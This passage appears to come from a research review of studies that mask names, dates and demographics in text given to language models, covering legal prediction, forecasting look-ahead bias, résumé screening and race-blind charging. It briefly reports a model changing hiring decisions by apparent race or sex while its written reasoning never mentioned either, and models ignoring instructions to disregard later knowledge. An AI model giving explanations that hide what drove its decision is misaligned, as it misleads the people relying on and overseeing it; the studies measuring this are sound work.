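| HIER-BERT, a BERT for long documents | 82.0 | 80.1 |

Chalkidis and colleagues ran each neural network five times. The losses for BiGRU-Att and HAN are smaller than the variation between runs, but HIER-BERT's loss of 1.9 points is probably real. The team suggests that HIER-BERT was biased, meaning that it had learned to use demographic information such as nationality.

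Another explanation is that masking removed relevant facts. The masking software, spaCy, normally labels names, dates and lengths of time, and a complaint about long detention depends on the last two. The masking also left words such as "he" and "she", so a model could still use the applicant's sex. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing bias from the effect of removing evidence.

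A small loss in performance also does not show that the models were reasoning about the law. The facts come from judgments, which courts write after reaching a decision, so the wording may hint at the result even when the parties' names are hidden. For example, *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) reports that France's highest civil and criminal court typically introduces an argument with "alors que" when it overturns a ruling and "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects the appeal.

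In 2026, Saha and colleagues used the same collection of human rights cases, but they trained three classifiers on the original text and masked people, dates, places and organizations only in the test cases. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test text | XLM-RoBERTa | BERT | ELECTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Type labels, such as [PERSON] | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Random strings | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
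| "XXXX" for every detail | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

No score fell by more than 0.03, although the average case had 86 details to hide. The differences between the methods are too small to rank them, although Saha and colleagues conclude that type labels do the least harm. BERT did slightly better with "XXXX". Cases with more identifiers were harder for the models even without masking, and the gap between scores on original and masked text stayed about the same. The researchers therefore attribute most of the difficulty to the length and complexity of those cases.

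Both experiments used a kind of question that is easy to answer from masked text. In one case that Chalkidis and colleagues describe, police officers beat a man for several hours and a doctor diagnosed concussion. The violation is obvious without his name or the city. Predicting which article of the human rights convention a state had violated is harder, and the team did not repeat that task with masked text.

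### Contracts

Masking also does little harm when models sort contract clauses by topic. Pal and colleagues tested BART and GPT-2, another small model from 2019, on two datasets from LexGLUE, a set of legal benchmarks. In LEDGAR, the model identifies the topic of a contract clause, and in EURLEX, it identifies the subjects of a European Union law. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Dataset and model | Original text | Redacted in training and test | Redacted in test only |
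| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEDGAR, BART | 87.0 | 87.0 | 85.7 |
| LEDGAR, GPT-2 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| EURLEX, BART | 66.3 | 66.3 | 65.2 |
| EURLEX, GPT-2 | 64.1 | 62.1 | 60.1 |

BART lost no points when trained on redacted text, so its small loss in the last column probably came from unfamiliar labels. GPT-2 lost two points on EURLEX even when trained on redacted text.

These tasks don't require a model to apply a contract. A clause saying "the laws of [LOCATION] govern this agreement" is still easy to recognize as a governing-law clause, but a lawyer can't tell from it which country's law applies.

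Braun and Matthes (2024) published 3,764 clauses from 93 German consumer contracts in *AGB-DE*. Lawyers had marked 179 of the clauses as potentially void. Braun and Matthes hid the companies' identities partly because wrongly accusing a company of using void terms could harm its business.

The software found only about a third of the names of companies and organizations, even though its developers had trained it on German legal texts. It replaced 724 names, and people checking its work had to remove another 1,338 company names.

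Braun and Matthes left some organizations visible, mainly shipping companies, payment providers and political bodies such as the European Union. They feared that hiding these would make the clauses harder to classify, but they did not measure the effect.

One clause shows why the exemption is sensible. It states that goods supplied by «NAME» remain the property of «NAME» until the customer has paid. A reader can assume that both labels refer to the seller. If the contract also replaced a payment provider's name with «NAME», it might be unclear who owned the goods.

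City names were also replaced, so a clause that sends disputes to the courts of «STADT» (German for "city") no longer shows whether a German customer would have to sue in Berlin or Shanghai.

Few published experiments compare a current large language model's answers on original and redacted versions of a contract, a client's file or the documents that parties exchange before trial. Pal and colleagues did not test Claude or GPT-4o on legal tasks, and none of the eleven benchmarks that Deußer and colleagues used is dedicated to law. The classifier results are a poor substitute, because a model could identify a clause as a limit on liability without being able to tell that the limit is lower than the price if both appear as [AMOUNT].

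### When names become the topic

Masking can help software identify legal content that names would otherwise obscure. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (Marulli, Panattoni and Bertini, 2025) applied topic modelling to 307 judgments of the Italian Supreme Court. Topic modelling groups similar passages and lists the words that distinguish each group. On the original text, many of those words were names of people, places and companies. After masking, legal terms took their place.

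The scoring formula explains much of this:

> w = tf × log(1 + (A − f + 0.5) / (f + 0.5))

Here tf is the number of times a word appears in one topic, f is the number of times it appears across all topics, and A is the average number of words per topic. A word scores highly if it is common in one topic and rare elsewhere.

Suppose A is 1,000. One topic mentions a litigant called Rossi 20 times, and no other topic mentions him. The same topic contains 15 of the 30 uses of "surety" (a guarantee of someone else's debt). Using natural logarithms, "Rossi" scores 78 and "surety" 52, so the litigant's name appears to describe the topic better. After masking, his 20 mentions become a person label that appears 900 times across all topics. The label scores only 2, so "surety" ranks first.

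The team also set the software to ignore placeholders when choosing words, so the formula isn't the only reason the placeholders disappeared. The evidence for the improvement is a comparison of word lists, not scores of topic quality before and after masking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4 then wrote topic descriptions close to a legal expert's, but they received only the masked version, so this does not show that masking helped them.

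### Hiding the judge and the court

A judge's name can predict an outcome even though it should be legally irrelevant. Zambrano studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. For each of 13 judges, he trained a model on that judge's rulings, and he trained a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The models used facts such as each parent's request, the child's preference and any history of abuse.

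Zambrano concludes that the specialist models were consistently more accurate. The best had an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best general model. But not every specialist beat the general model in the two sets of results from random forests, which combine many decision trees. Nine of the 13 did in the first set and 11 did in the second.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Zambrano tested each specialist on its own judge's cases, which may have been easier to predict than the cases used to test the general model. The test sets contained only 62 to 165 rulings. One of the highest-scoring specialists had seven shared-custody rulings in its test set, and these counted for a third of its score.

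Zambrano also cites stronger evidence that judges matter. In a 2020 study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, a model given only the judges' surnames predicted outcomes with 65% accuracy. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta studied asylum decisions and found that the judge's identity predicted the outcome better than the legal grounds for the claim did. When they kept only the cases of six unusually generous or strict judges, their model's F1 score rose from 89.8% to 93.8%.

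A judge's identity can still help predict rulings after a pseudonym replaces the name. French law forbids using judges' names to analyze or predict their decisions, so Zambrano replaced the names with words such as "Babiche" and "Gargote". Each judge kept the same word throughout, which let the models learn that judge's habits. Software that restarts the numbering of people in each document would prevent this, because a judge might be [PERSON_4] in one ruling and [PERSON_2] in the next.

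*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes another approach, stopping a model from memorizing identifiers during training. In a test on 15,496 sentences from judgments, where the labelled details included judges, lawyers and courts, it reports that this approach balanced privacy and usefulness better than the alternatives it compared.

Hiding the judge would probably make forecasts less accurate, although Zambrano did not test this. That would be a loss for a lawyer deciding whether to appeal, who wants the most accurate forecast, including one based on the judge's habits. But a judge who asks a model to check the reasoning in a draft ruling should not get a different answer depending on which judge's name is on it.

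The name of the court may need hiding too, and it can appear in unexpected places, such as a code inside Dutch case numbers. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on questions such as what type of ruling a text was. The texts often contained the answer, and masking the words that gave it away, including the Dutch court codes, sharply lowered most models' scores. On one Polish task, masking cut the accuracy of a simple word search from 66.5% to 33%, while the models still scored 57% to 71%. A drop after masking can therefore mean that a model had been copying the answer, rather than that it had lost a fact it needed for legal reasoning.

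### Pseudonyms as a clue

Courts also use pseudonyms, and in some countries a pseudonym reveals something about the case. Henderson and colleagues compared the rules. German courts leave all identifying information out of published civil judgments, so readers can infer little about the dispute from a missing name. American federal courts normally name adults, but may allow a pseudonym such as "Jane Doe" if, for example, a party alleges sexual assault.

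Language models can learn these conventions. Henderson and colleagues trained a small model on US immigration appeals, some of which give the applicant's full name and others only initials. It predicted which passages should use initials with an F1 score of about 80%. The team then added sentences to unrelated biographies. The model was more likely to recommend initials if the added sentence described the person as seeking asylum or as a victim of torture, and less likely if it mentioned a criminal offence.

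The second experiment used about 500 paragraphs from court opinions that contained "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". The team replaced the pseudonym with each of 100 ordinary names and compared the probabilities that two models assigned to the versions. A BERT model trained on legal texts favoured "Jane Doe" more strongly than a standard BERT did. The legal model also slightly favoured the pseudonym in ordinary biographies, but this didn't account for the whole difference.

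These experiments show that models associate certain subjects with pseudonyms. A model that reads "Jane Doe" may also be more likely to assume that the case involves a sexual assault or another sensitive matter, but Henderson and colleagues did not test this. If so, software that replaces every woman's name in an American contract dispute with "Jane Doe" could mislead the model about the case. An ordinary invented name or a label such as [BUYER] would avoid that.

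## Hiding names so that a model cannot recall the outcome

A language model asked to predict an old court ruling may have been trained on it. Economists have the same problem when they test whether a model can forecast share prices, because its training text often includes later news about the same companies. They call the resulting advantage look-ahead bias, or hindsight, and many try to prevent it by hiding names and dates.

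On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by about 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. If it also predicted a rise after reading the headline about the loan, that would be no evidence that it can interpret headlines.

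Telling a model to ignore information after a certain date does not stop it from recalling outcomes. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. Its answers were right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For quarters after the actual end of its training data, accuracy was 40%.

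*Fake Date Tests* (2026) reports a similar failure to follow instructions, and also tests the effect of changing the date. Given the economic statistics available on 15 November 2008, every model tested made lower forecasts when the prompt stated the real date than when it stated a false one. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since a forecaster in November 2008 already knew about the banking crisis.

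Hiding names makes a fall in accuracy hard to interpret, because the model may be recalling less or the text may contain less information. For example, an annual income of $10 million would be terrible for Apple but excellent for a firm that had never made a profit. If the text is reduced to "[FIRM_1] earned [AMOUNT_1]", a reader can't tell whether the result was good or bad.

### Subtracting an older model's loss

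One way to separate the effect of memory from the effect of lost information is to repeat the test on a control model whose training ended before the events. This model cannot recall the outcomes, so any drop in its performance when the names are hidden must come from lost information. Subtracting that drop from the newer model's drop estimates the effect of memory.

Suppose two models predict which of 1,000 companies went bankrupt in 2022.

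| Model | Names visible | Names hidden | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on text up to 2024 | 84% | 66% | 18 points |
| Trained on text up to 2021 | 70% | 63% | 7 points |

The estimated effect of memory is 18 − 7 = 11 points. This assumes that hiding names removes the same amount of useful information for both models, which may be false. If the newer model is better at using names, for example because it knows which firms have rich parent companies, it might lose 12 points because it can no longer use that knowledge, leaving only 6 for memory. And if the older model is little better than guessing, its score can barely fall, so nearly all of the newer model's loss is attributed to memory.

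In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) applied this design to 2,554 claims. Fact-checkers had already judged 819 of them true ("supported") and 1,735 false ("refuted"). They asked Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model from 2025, whether each claim was true, without giving it any evidence. Then Lu and Setiawan replaced names, places, dates and similar details with numbered placeholders and asked again.

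After masking, Qwen's accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.710 to 0.678, but the model had moved close to always answering "refuted", which would score 0.679. It correctly judged about 240 fewer true claims and about 160 more false ones.

The control was GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. The table gives the share of true claims that each model called true. Phi-4 is a second model trained after the events.

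| Model | Original | Masked | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0.291 |
| phi-4 | 0.277 | 0.039 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.394 | 0.686 | −0.292 |

Subtracting GPT-2-XL's loss from Qwen's gives 0.582 (the inputs are rounded), with a 95% interval of 0.533 to 0.630. Lu and Setiawan take this as evidence that Qwen's loss came mostly from memory. The figure is the difference between the two models' changes in how often they call true claims true, not a drop in accuracy or the share of Qwen's answers that came from memory. Half of it comes from GPT-2-XL, which called more claims true once the names were removed. Counting that half as memory requires assuming that Qwen would have changed in the same way if it had remembered nothing.

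A second check in the paper removes this drift. If masking only makes a model more inclined to answer "false", its confidence that a claim is true should fall equally for true and false claims. Qwen's average confidence fell by 0.279 for true claims and 0.089 for false ones, a difference of 0.190. For GPT-2-XL the difference was 0.009. Subtracting this from Qwen's difference leaves 0.181, compared with 0.366 for true claims alone, so about half of the apparent effect was drift.

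Even the smaller figure includes effects other than hindsight. GPT-2-XL's accuracy on the original claims was 0.606, worse than always answering "refuted", so it had little fact-checking ability for masking to reduce. It also lacks information made public between 2017 and the date of each claim, which a fact-checker at the time could have used. And masking made some claims impossible to check. For example, "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became "[GPE_1] has developed a new vaccine to fight [PERSON_1]", and Qwen's confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

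A better control would be a model as capable as the newer one but with an earlier training cutoff. Gao and colleagues mention a step toward this, a 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on a trillion tokens of text filtered by date.

### Testing on events after the cutoff

Another solution is to use only events from after the model's training data ended, so that their outcomes are not in that data. Any drop in performance from masking is then due to the information it removes.

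Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, did this with 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with analysts. The calls took place between November 2023 and December 2024, after the October 2023 knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o mini, the main model tested. The model estimated how likely S&P was to downgrade each company's credit rating within 12 months.

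The team masked the transcripts in two ways. In one, entity-recognition software replaced details with numbered placeholders. In the other, GPT-4o mini masked and paraphrased the text, stopping after three rounds or once it could no longer identify the company or date. The team also made versions that each kept one of four groups of detail and masked the rest. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of a real downgrade rises when the model's score rises by one standard deviation. A larger number means the score is more informative.

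| Details left in the transcript | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| All | 6.1 |
| Only numbers, amounts and dates | 5.8 |
| Only people, organizations and nationalities | 5.8 |
| Only products, events, laws and similar names | 5.1 |
| Only places | 4.9 |
| None, masked by GPT-4o mini | 4.9 |
| None, masked by entity-recognition software | 4.7 |

Most of the signal that masking removes evidently comes from numbers and the names of people and firms. When Wu and colleagues put the original and masked scores into the same regression, the masked score added nothing detectable.

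Masking also changed the model's reasons. The team asked it to rate ten factors that S&P uses and to support each rating with a quotation. After the software masked the transcripts, only 34% of the model's reasons about a company's competitive position still rested on the same passage. On most of the ten factors, the model also rated the masked transcripts as riskier, on average, than the originals. Wu and colleagues attribute about 59% of the lost predictive power to the model rating the same passages differently and 41% to it choosing different passages.

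To test for hindsight, they added calls from the year before the cutoff. If the model recalled downgrades, its scores should have predicted them better for that year. The increase was 0.5 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was the same when they predicted only three months ahead, which makes it more likely that the training data covered the outcome. This is only weak evidence against hindsight, because the margin of error on the 12-month test allows for an advantage of about 2.5 points.

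The original text was also better than the masked text for predicting share-price volatility, capital spending, sales growth and the market's reaction to a call. In the cutoff test for market reactions, however, the model's scores were significantly less informative before the cutoff than after it, which neither hindsight nor its absence would explain. Wu and colleagues now call that test uninformative, although an earlier version of the paper used it to argue that hindsight mattered little.

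### When hiding the name improves a forecast

In an older experiment, Glasserman and Lin (2023) found that masking helped (*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*). They asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, first with the company's name and then with "Blahblahblah" replacing the name and related products. A simulated trader bought after good news, bet against the share after bad news, and held each position for about a day. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before and after GPT-3.5's cutoff in September 2021.

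| Headlines | Period | Name visible | Name hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies of all sizes | Before cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Companies of all sizes | After cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Large companies (S&P 500) | Before cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Large companies (S&P 500) | After cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Only the pre-cutoff gain for large companies is statistically significant at the 5% level. Glasserman and Lin reason that hindsight can only raise returns, so something else must have lowered them when the name was visible. They call this the distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge about a company interferes with its reading of the headline. The TruthfulQA gains from masking may have a similar cause.

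But remembering later events can also make a forecast worse, as one of Glasserman and Lin's examples suggests. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan if it saw the name and good if it did not. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%. If the model remembered the collapse, that memory made its one-day forecast wrong. Glasserman and Lin count this as distraction, so better forecasts after masking names do not show that the model remembered little.

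The subtraction from the fact-checking study can also compare two periods instead of two models. For companies of all sizes, hiding the name raised returns by 5.9 basis points a day before the cutoff and lowered them by 5.2 after it, which suggests that memory reduced the trader's returns by about 11 points a day. For large companies, hiding the name raised returns by 3.1 points before the cutoff and 6.2 after it, which suggests that memory increased returns by about 3. Both estimates are imprecise because the later period has only 314 trading days. They also assume that, apart from memory, a name was equally useful in both periods, although markets rose for much of the first and fell for most of the second.

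For the downgrades Wu and colleagues studied, masking with the software lowered performance by 1.8 points before the training cutoff and 1.4 points after it, so memory accounts for perhaps 0.4 points of the earlier drop.

The two studies' results differ partly because they hid different things. Glasserman and Lin removed a company's name and products but left the figures, while Wu and colleagues also removed figures and dates. The kind of text matters too. A headline such as "profit falls as overseas unit struggles" is clear without a name. When Wu and colleagues masked 52,716 headlines, the link between the scores and returns weakened only slightly.

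Gao and colleagues did find hindsight, using a test that needs no masking. They repeated the Kodak question for many companies and dates and added the probabilities of "up" and "down". A high total means that the model responds as if the outcome were known. They then checked whether its forecasts from real headlines were more accurate when the total was high. An increase of one standard deviation in the total strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. For forecasts of capital spending from earnings calls, the figure was 12%.

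This test targets memories of a few famous events, which Wu and colleagues could have missed by comparing whole years. Its weakness is that memorable days may also have unusually clear headlines. The pattern vanished after the cutoff, as it would if the model had been relying on hindsight, but by then the totals were close to zero almost everywhere, which left little variation to test.

### Companies that models recognize anyway

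Masking cannot prevent recall if the model works out which company the text describes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in an earnings call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still named the company, the quarter and the year. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models released in October 2026 identified the company behind masked news 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. A model that identifies the company could then recall its returns, though it may not remember them.

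More thorough masking can reduce recognition. In Wu and colleagues' transcripts, 67% of the firms were still identifiable after masking by software, compared with 9% after repeated masking and paraphrasing by GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o mini method's inventors also tested it on more than 500,000 news articles, according to an abstract published by the Universidad de Chile. When a model could no longer identify the company, the original and masked articles received the same sentiment more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. These results are compatible with the model using little hindsight on the original articles and masking removing little useful information, at least for sentiment in news.

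Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, swap details between texts instead of masking them all. They show that removing names is not enough, using a call by the chip maker AMD that models could identify from its mention of a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Their program finds passages with similar meanings in different companies' calls and swaps details such as the organizations and products they mention. On 35 calls from 2018, this cut the share of swapped passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched to the right company from 93% to 60%, and the share that GPT-4o matched from 89% to 56%. Each run changed only about 4% of the passages, so a model reading a whole call would still have many clues.

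Swapping also makes the text false. After one swap between Cadence and Synopsys, two rival makers of chip-design software, a passage said the wrong customer had chosen the wrong product, and both models mistook each company for the other. A forecasting model misled this way could recall the rival's results. Greve and Sablica showed that swapping makes companies harder to identify, and they measured how far it changed numerical representations of the text's meaning. But they did not test forecasts, so their experiment does not show whether forecasts from swapped text are free of hindsight or as accurate as before.

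Masking is easier when the useful information is numerical. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, had models trade Chinese shares using only prices and price-based statistics. They hid stock codes, dates, both or neither, but calculated the statistics from the real prices. When ten models tried to identify the masked stocks, none got more than 3% right on its first guess.

With stock codes visible and no market data, Step-3.5-Flash, the model studied most closely, still bought shares, which it could only have chosen from memory. With codes and dates hidden, it kept its money in cash. When it could look up market data, hiding the codes and dates barely changed its median return, which was −2.11% with everything visible and −1.83% with them hidden. The model's stated reasons did change, from a company's reputation to its price statistics.

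## Whether hiding names and demographics makes judgments fairer

Economists hide company names so that a model can't use what it remembers about the companies. Employers and prosecutors use blinding, which means hiding people's names, to keep sex and ethnicity from affecting their decisions. The argument for blinding is that a model can't treat men and women differently if it can't tell an applicant's sex, and nobody has to identify the model's biases first.

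Hiding a demographic trait helps only if the model would otherwise have treated people differently because of it and the rest of the text doesn't reveal it. Hiding the trait does harm if it should affect the decision, as a patient's age should in an emergency department.

The rest of the text often reveals the hidden trait through details that researchers call proxies. A résumé without a name may still mention a women's college, a mosque or a neighbourhood. Redaction software also misses some groups' names more often than others', including in patient records, so blinding can be least effective for the people who most need it.

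### How weak clues add up

Subtle details can also be proxies for gender. If half the applicants for a job are women, an anonymous résumé that mentions a dance club, baking and volunteering at a library could suggest that the applicant is more likely than not a woman.

| Clue | Women who mention it | Men who mention it | Chance of a woman, from this clue alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dance club | 12% | 4% | 75% |
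| Baking | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| Library volunteering | 9% | 6% | 60% |

Women are 3 times as likely as men to mention the first, 2 times as likely to mention the second and 1.5 times as likely to mention the third. The odds before reading the résumé are 1 to 1, and each clue multiplies them:

> 1 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1, so there is a 90% probability that the applicant is a woman. This assumes that the clues are unrelated within each sex. If dancers are also more likely to bake, the second clue adds less. Deleting the dance club, the most obvious clue, still leaves odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

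### Résumés without names

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with résumés for jobs in Singapore. A model wrote one neutral résumé for each of 100 job descriptions. The team then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, or 4,000 in total, and kept the qualifications the same across all versions for a given job.

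When Gemini 3 Flash guessed applicants' gender from their languages alone, its F1 score was 0.47, about as good as chance. The score rose to 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. For ethnicity, languages alone gave a score of about 0.97.

Eighteen models then judged the résumés in two tests. In one, they compared each variant with the neutral résumé and could declare a tie. In the other, they scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Chinese and Caucasian applicants usually did best, and Indian and Malay applicants worst. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the share of comparisons won and 6.3 percentage points in how often a group reached the top score for a job.

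The models agreed on the order of the eight groups too often for chance to explain it, although chance alone would produce some gap. The added details might also have been relevant to the jobs, since a robotics club may suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a test with four models in which only the stated language differed, and the Chinese version still won most often. Because the added details were deliberately stereotypical, the results show how models respond to strong clues but are a poor estimate of how much discrimination real applicants face.

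An earlier experiment, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), found a bias in a different direction. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from IT workers, with names that suggested the applicant's race and sex, and told the models not to discriminate. The instruction prevented bias until the prompt also described the employer, using text from Meta's careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants. They also favored women over men, though usually by less.

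Anonymizing résumés did not reliably prevent racial bias. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymized résumés saying the applicant belonged to an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Open-weight models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges. The gap reached 7.6 points across this test and another with a highly selective employer.

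Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking for an explanation before the decision slightly widened the average gaps, although the effect varied between models. An employer therefore cannot rely on explanations to detect bias, or assume that the bias always favours the same group.

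### Removing race inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction that corresponds to race. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

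> v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about one group average 3 and texts about the other average −1, the midpoint is 1. An activation at 2.6 moves to 1 along u and is otherwise unchanged. The team did the same for gender.

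This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Three models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, by between 0.1 and 1.1 points, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 3.7.

The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios that didn't involve colleges, yet they also reduced the college gap. This suggests that the models were treating the college as a sign of race, not only of a good education. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model through its provider can't apply it.

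### Languages and forced choices

Tan and colleagues never tested a résumé's other details without the languages, so their results don't show that deleting the languages would hide an applicant's ethnicity. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested such details in *Beyond the Name*, using 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language. The résumés differed in their descriptions of community work, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background.

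Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 76% of the time, even though they could answer "cannot determine". They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, each model's accuracy fell somewhere between 9% and 69%. Deleting the language field is therefore not enough to hide the background, but also removing the explicit clues would make it much harder for some models to guess.

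Chen and Xiao also tested whether these clues affected decisions, using 41,717 comparisons between pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection rate for minority applicants was 0.39 times the rate for Anglo applicants, as it would be if minority applicants won 28 of 100 comparisons and Anglo applicants won 72. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, the disparity disappeared, and seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the comparisons ties.

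Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice had created a false impression of bias. Forcing a choice does exaggerate small differences. A model that would score two applicants 84.1 and 84.0 may pick the higher-scoring one every time, which looks like a strong preference. The models also tended to choose whichever résumé came first, and to choose résumés with neutral extra text over those that suggested any background, including Anglo.

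These habits do not fully explain the ratio. The study's main comparisons showed each pair of résumés in both orders, which cancels out a preference for the first résumé, so a slight preference for Anglo applicants may have remained. That could matter to an employer who asks a model to choose between two finalists, but it would matter much less for scoring, where the average difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

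The study weakens the earlier conclusions that languages are the main way a résumé reveals ethnicity and that a lopsided result in a forced choice indicates a large bias. It does not overturn Tan and colleagues' comparisons, which allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders. One weakness of those comparisons is that the neutral résumé was shorter than the variants. However, a general preference for longer or shorter résumés would affect all eight groups, so it is unlikely to explain the gaps between them. Karvonen and Marks's result also stands, because their models judged each résumé separately.

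The studies disagree about how much the clues matter. Most models in Chen and Xiao's yes-or-no test shortlisted every applicant, so that test could not settle the question. Karvonen and Marks found bias when they told models to accept only the top 10%. The studies also used different models, countries and clues. An employer would have to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and a realistic number of places on the shortlist.

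### Clues that a model adds

A model can also introduce clues when it writes or edits a résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write résumés from 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company. They paired each profile with 40 names, half male and half female, so each model wrote 1,200 résumés. They then deleted the names, neutralized gendered job titles, and trained a simple classifier to guess the gender of the deleted name from the remaining words.

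The classifier identified gender correctly for 88% of résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83% of those by GPT-4o mini and 67% of those by Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The most revealing word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. GPT-4o mini used "Fachmann", the masculine form, more often for men. The team's software changed both "Fachmann" and its feminine equivalent, "Fachfrau", to "Fach-mann/-frau". This combined form still suggested a man, because GPT-4o mini usually called women "Fachkraft".

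Replacing all three words with the same one would remove this clue, but others would probably remain. A safer approach is to hide the name before the model writes the résumé, so that the name can't affect the wording. The same classifier was only 50% to 52% accurate at distinguishing German from Turkish names for these three models. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether the gender clues affected hiring decisions.

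### Race-blind charging in California

Prosecutors decide whether to charge a suspect partly by reading police reports. A California law passed in 2022 requires the state's prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a copy of the report that hides people's names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour. A language model can redact the report, but a prosecutor makes the decision.

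In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a redaction program they helped develop. Prosecutors used the program, which runs on GPT-4.1, in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. bc2 also hides details that the law lets prosecutors see, such as addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, hairstyles and eye colour.

The team tested bc2's redaction on 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions. They used GPT-5.5 to look for anything bc2 had missed, and a sample of human labels to correct for GPT-5.5's mistakes. bc2 left in at least one detail that the law requires prosecutors to hide in 3.3% of the reports, or 6.7% when locations are also counted. This measure is strict because one missed name in a long report counts as a failure. Presidio, the general-purpose redaction software, missed at least one name in 71.3% of the reports.

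An earlier version of bc2 failed on 30.0% of the reports by the broader measure. For example, it sometimes missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The team improved the instructions after studying these errors, but tested the new version on the same reports, so its failure rate may be higher on new ones.

Even perfect redaction would leave clues to race, such as clothing, vehicles or the way someone speaks. To measure these clues, Walia and colleagues used 1,445 reports that stated the race of a single arrested person. Grok 4.3 rated how strongly each kind of detail suggested that the person was not white, and a statistical model combined the ratings. For each set of redaction rules, the team then left out the ratings for details those rules would hide.

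The table shows how often the statistical model would rank a report about a non-white person above one about a white person from the same county. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Information available | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Everything in the report | 0.821 |
| What remains under California's rules | 0.702 |
| What remains under bc2's rules | 0.627 |
| Only the county, the alleged offence and basic features of the report | 0.529 |

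California's rules leave a score well above the 0.529 that a prosecutor could reach from basic information. Hiding locations and more physical descriptions removes about 43% of that difference. The estimates are fairly imprecise, and the 95% intervals for the two sets of rules overlap slightly. The remaining clues may also look stronger than they are, because Grok apparently rated the original reports. Reading that a suspect was Black could have influenced its rating of the suspect's clothes.

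The result is less favourable than an earlier claim by the developers. Computational Policy Lab's *Blind Charging* describes pilots in San Francisco and Yolo County in which a previous program hid race "close to the theoretical limit". That program needed adjusting for each police department, and without adjustment it left at least one name in 95.5% of the reports in the new test.

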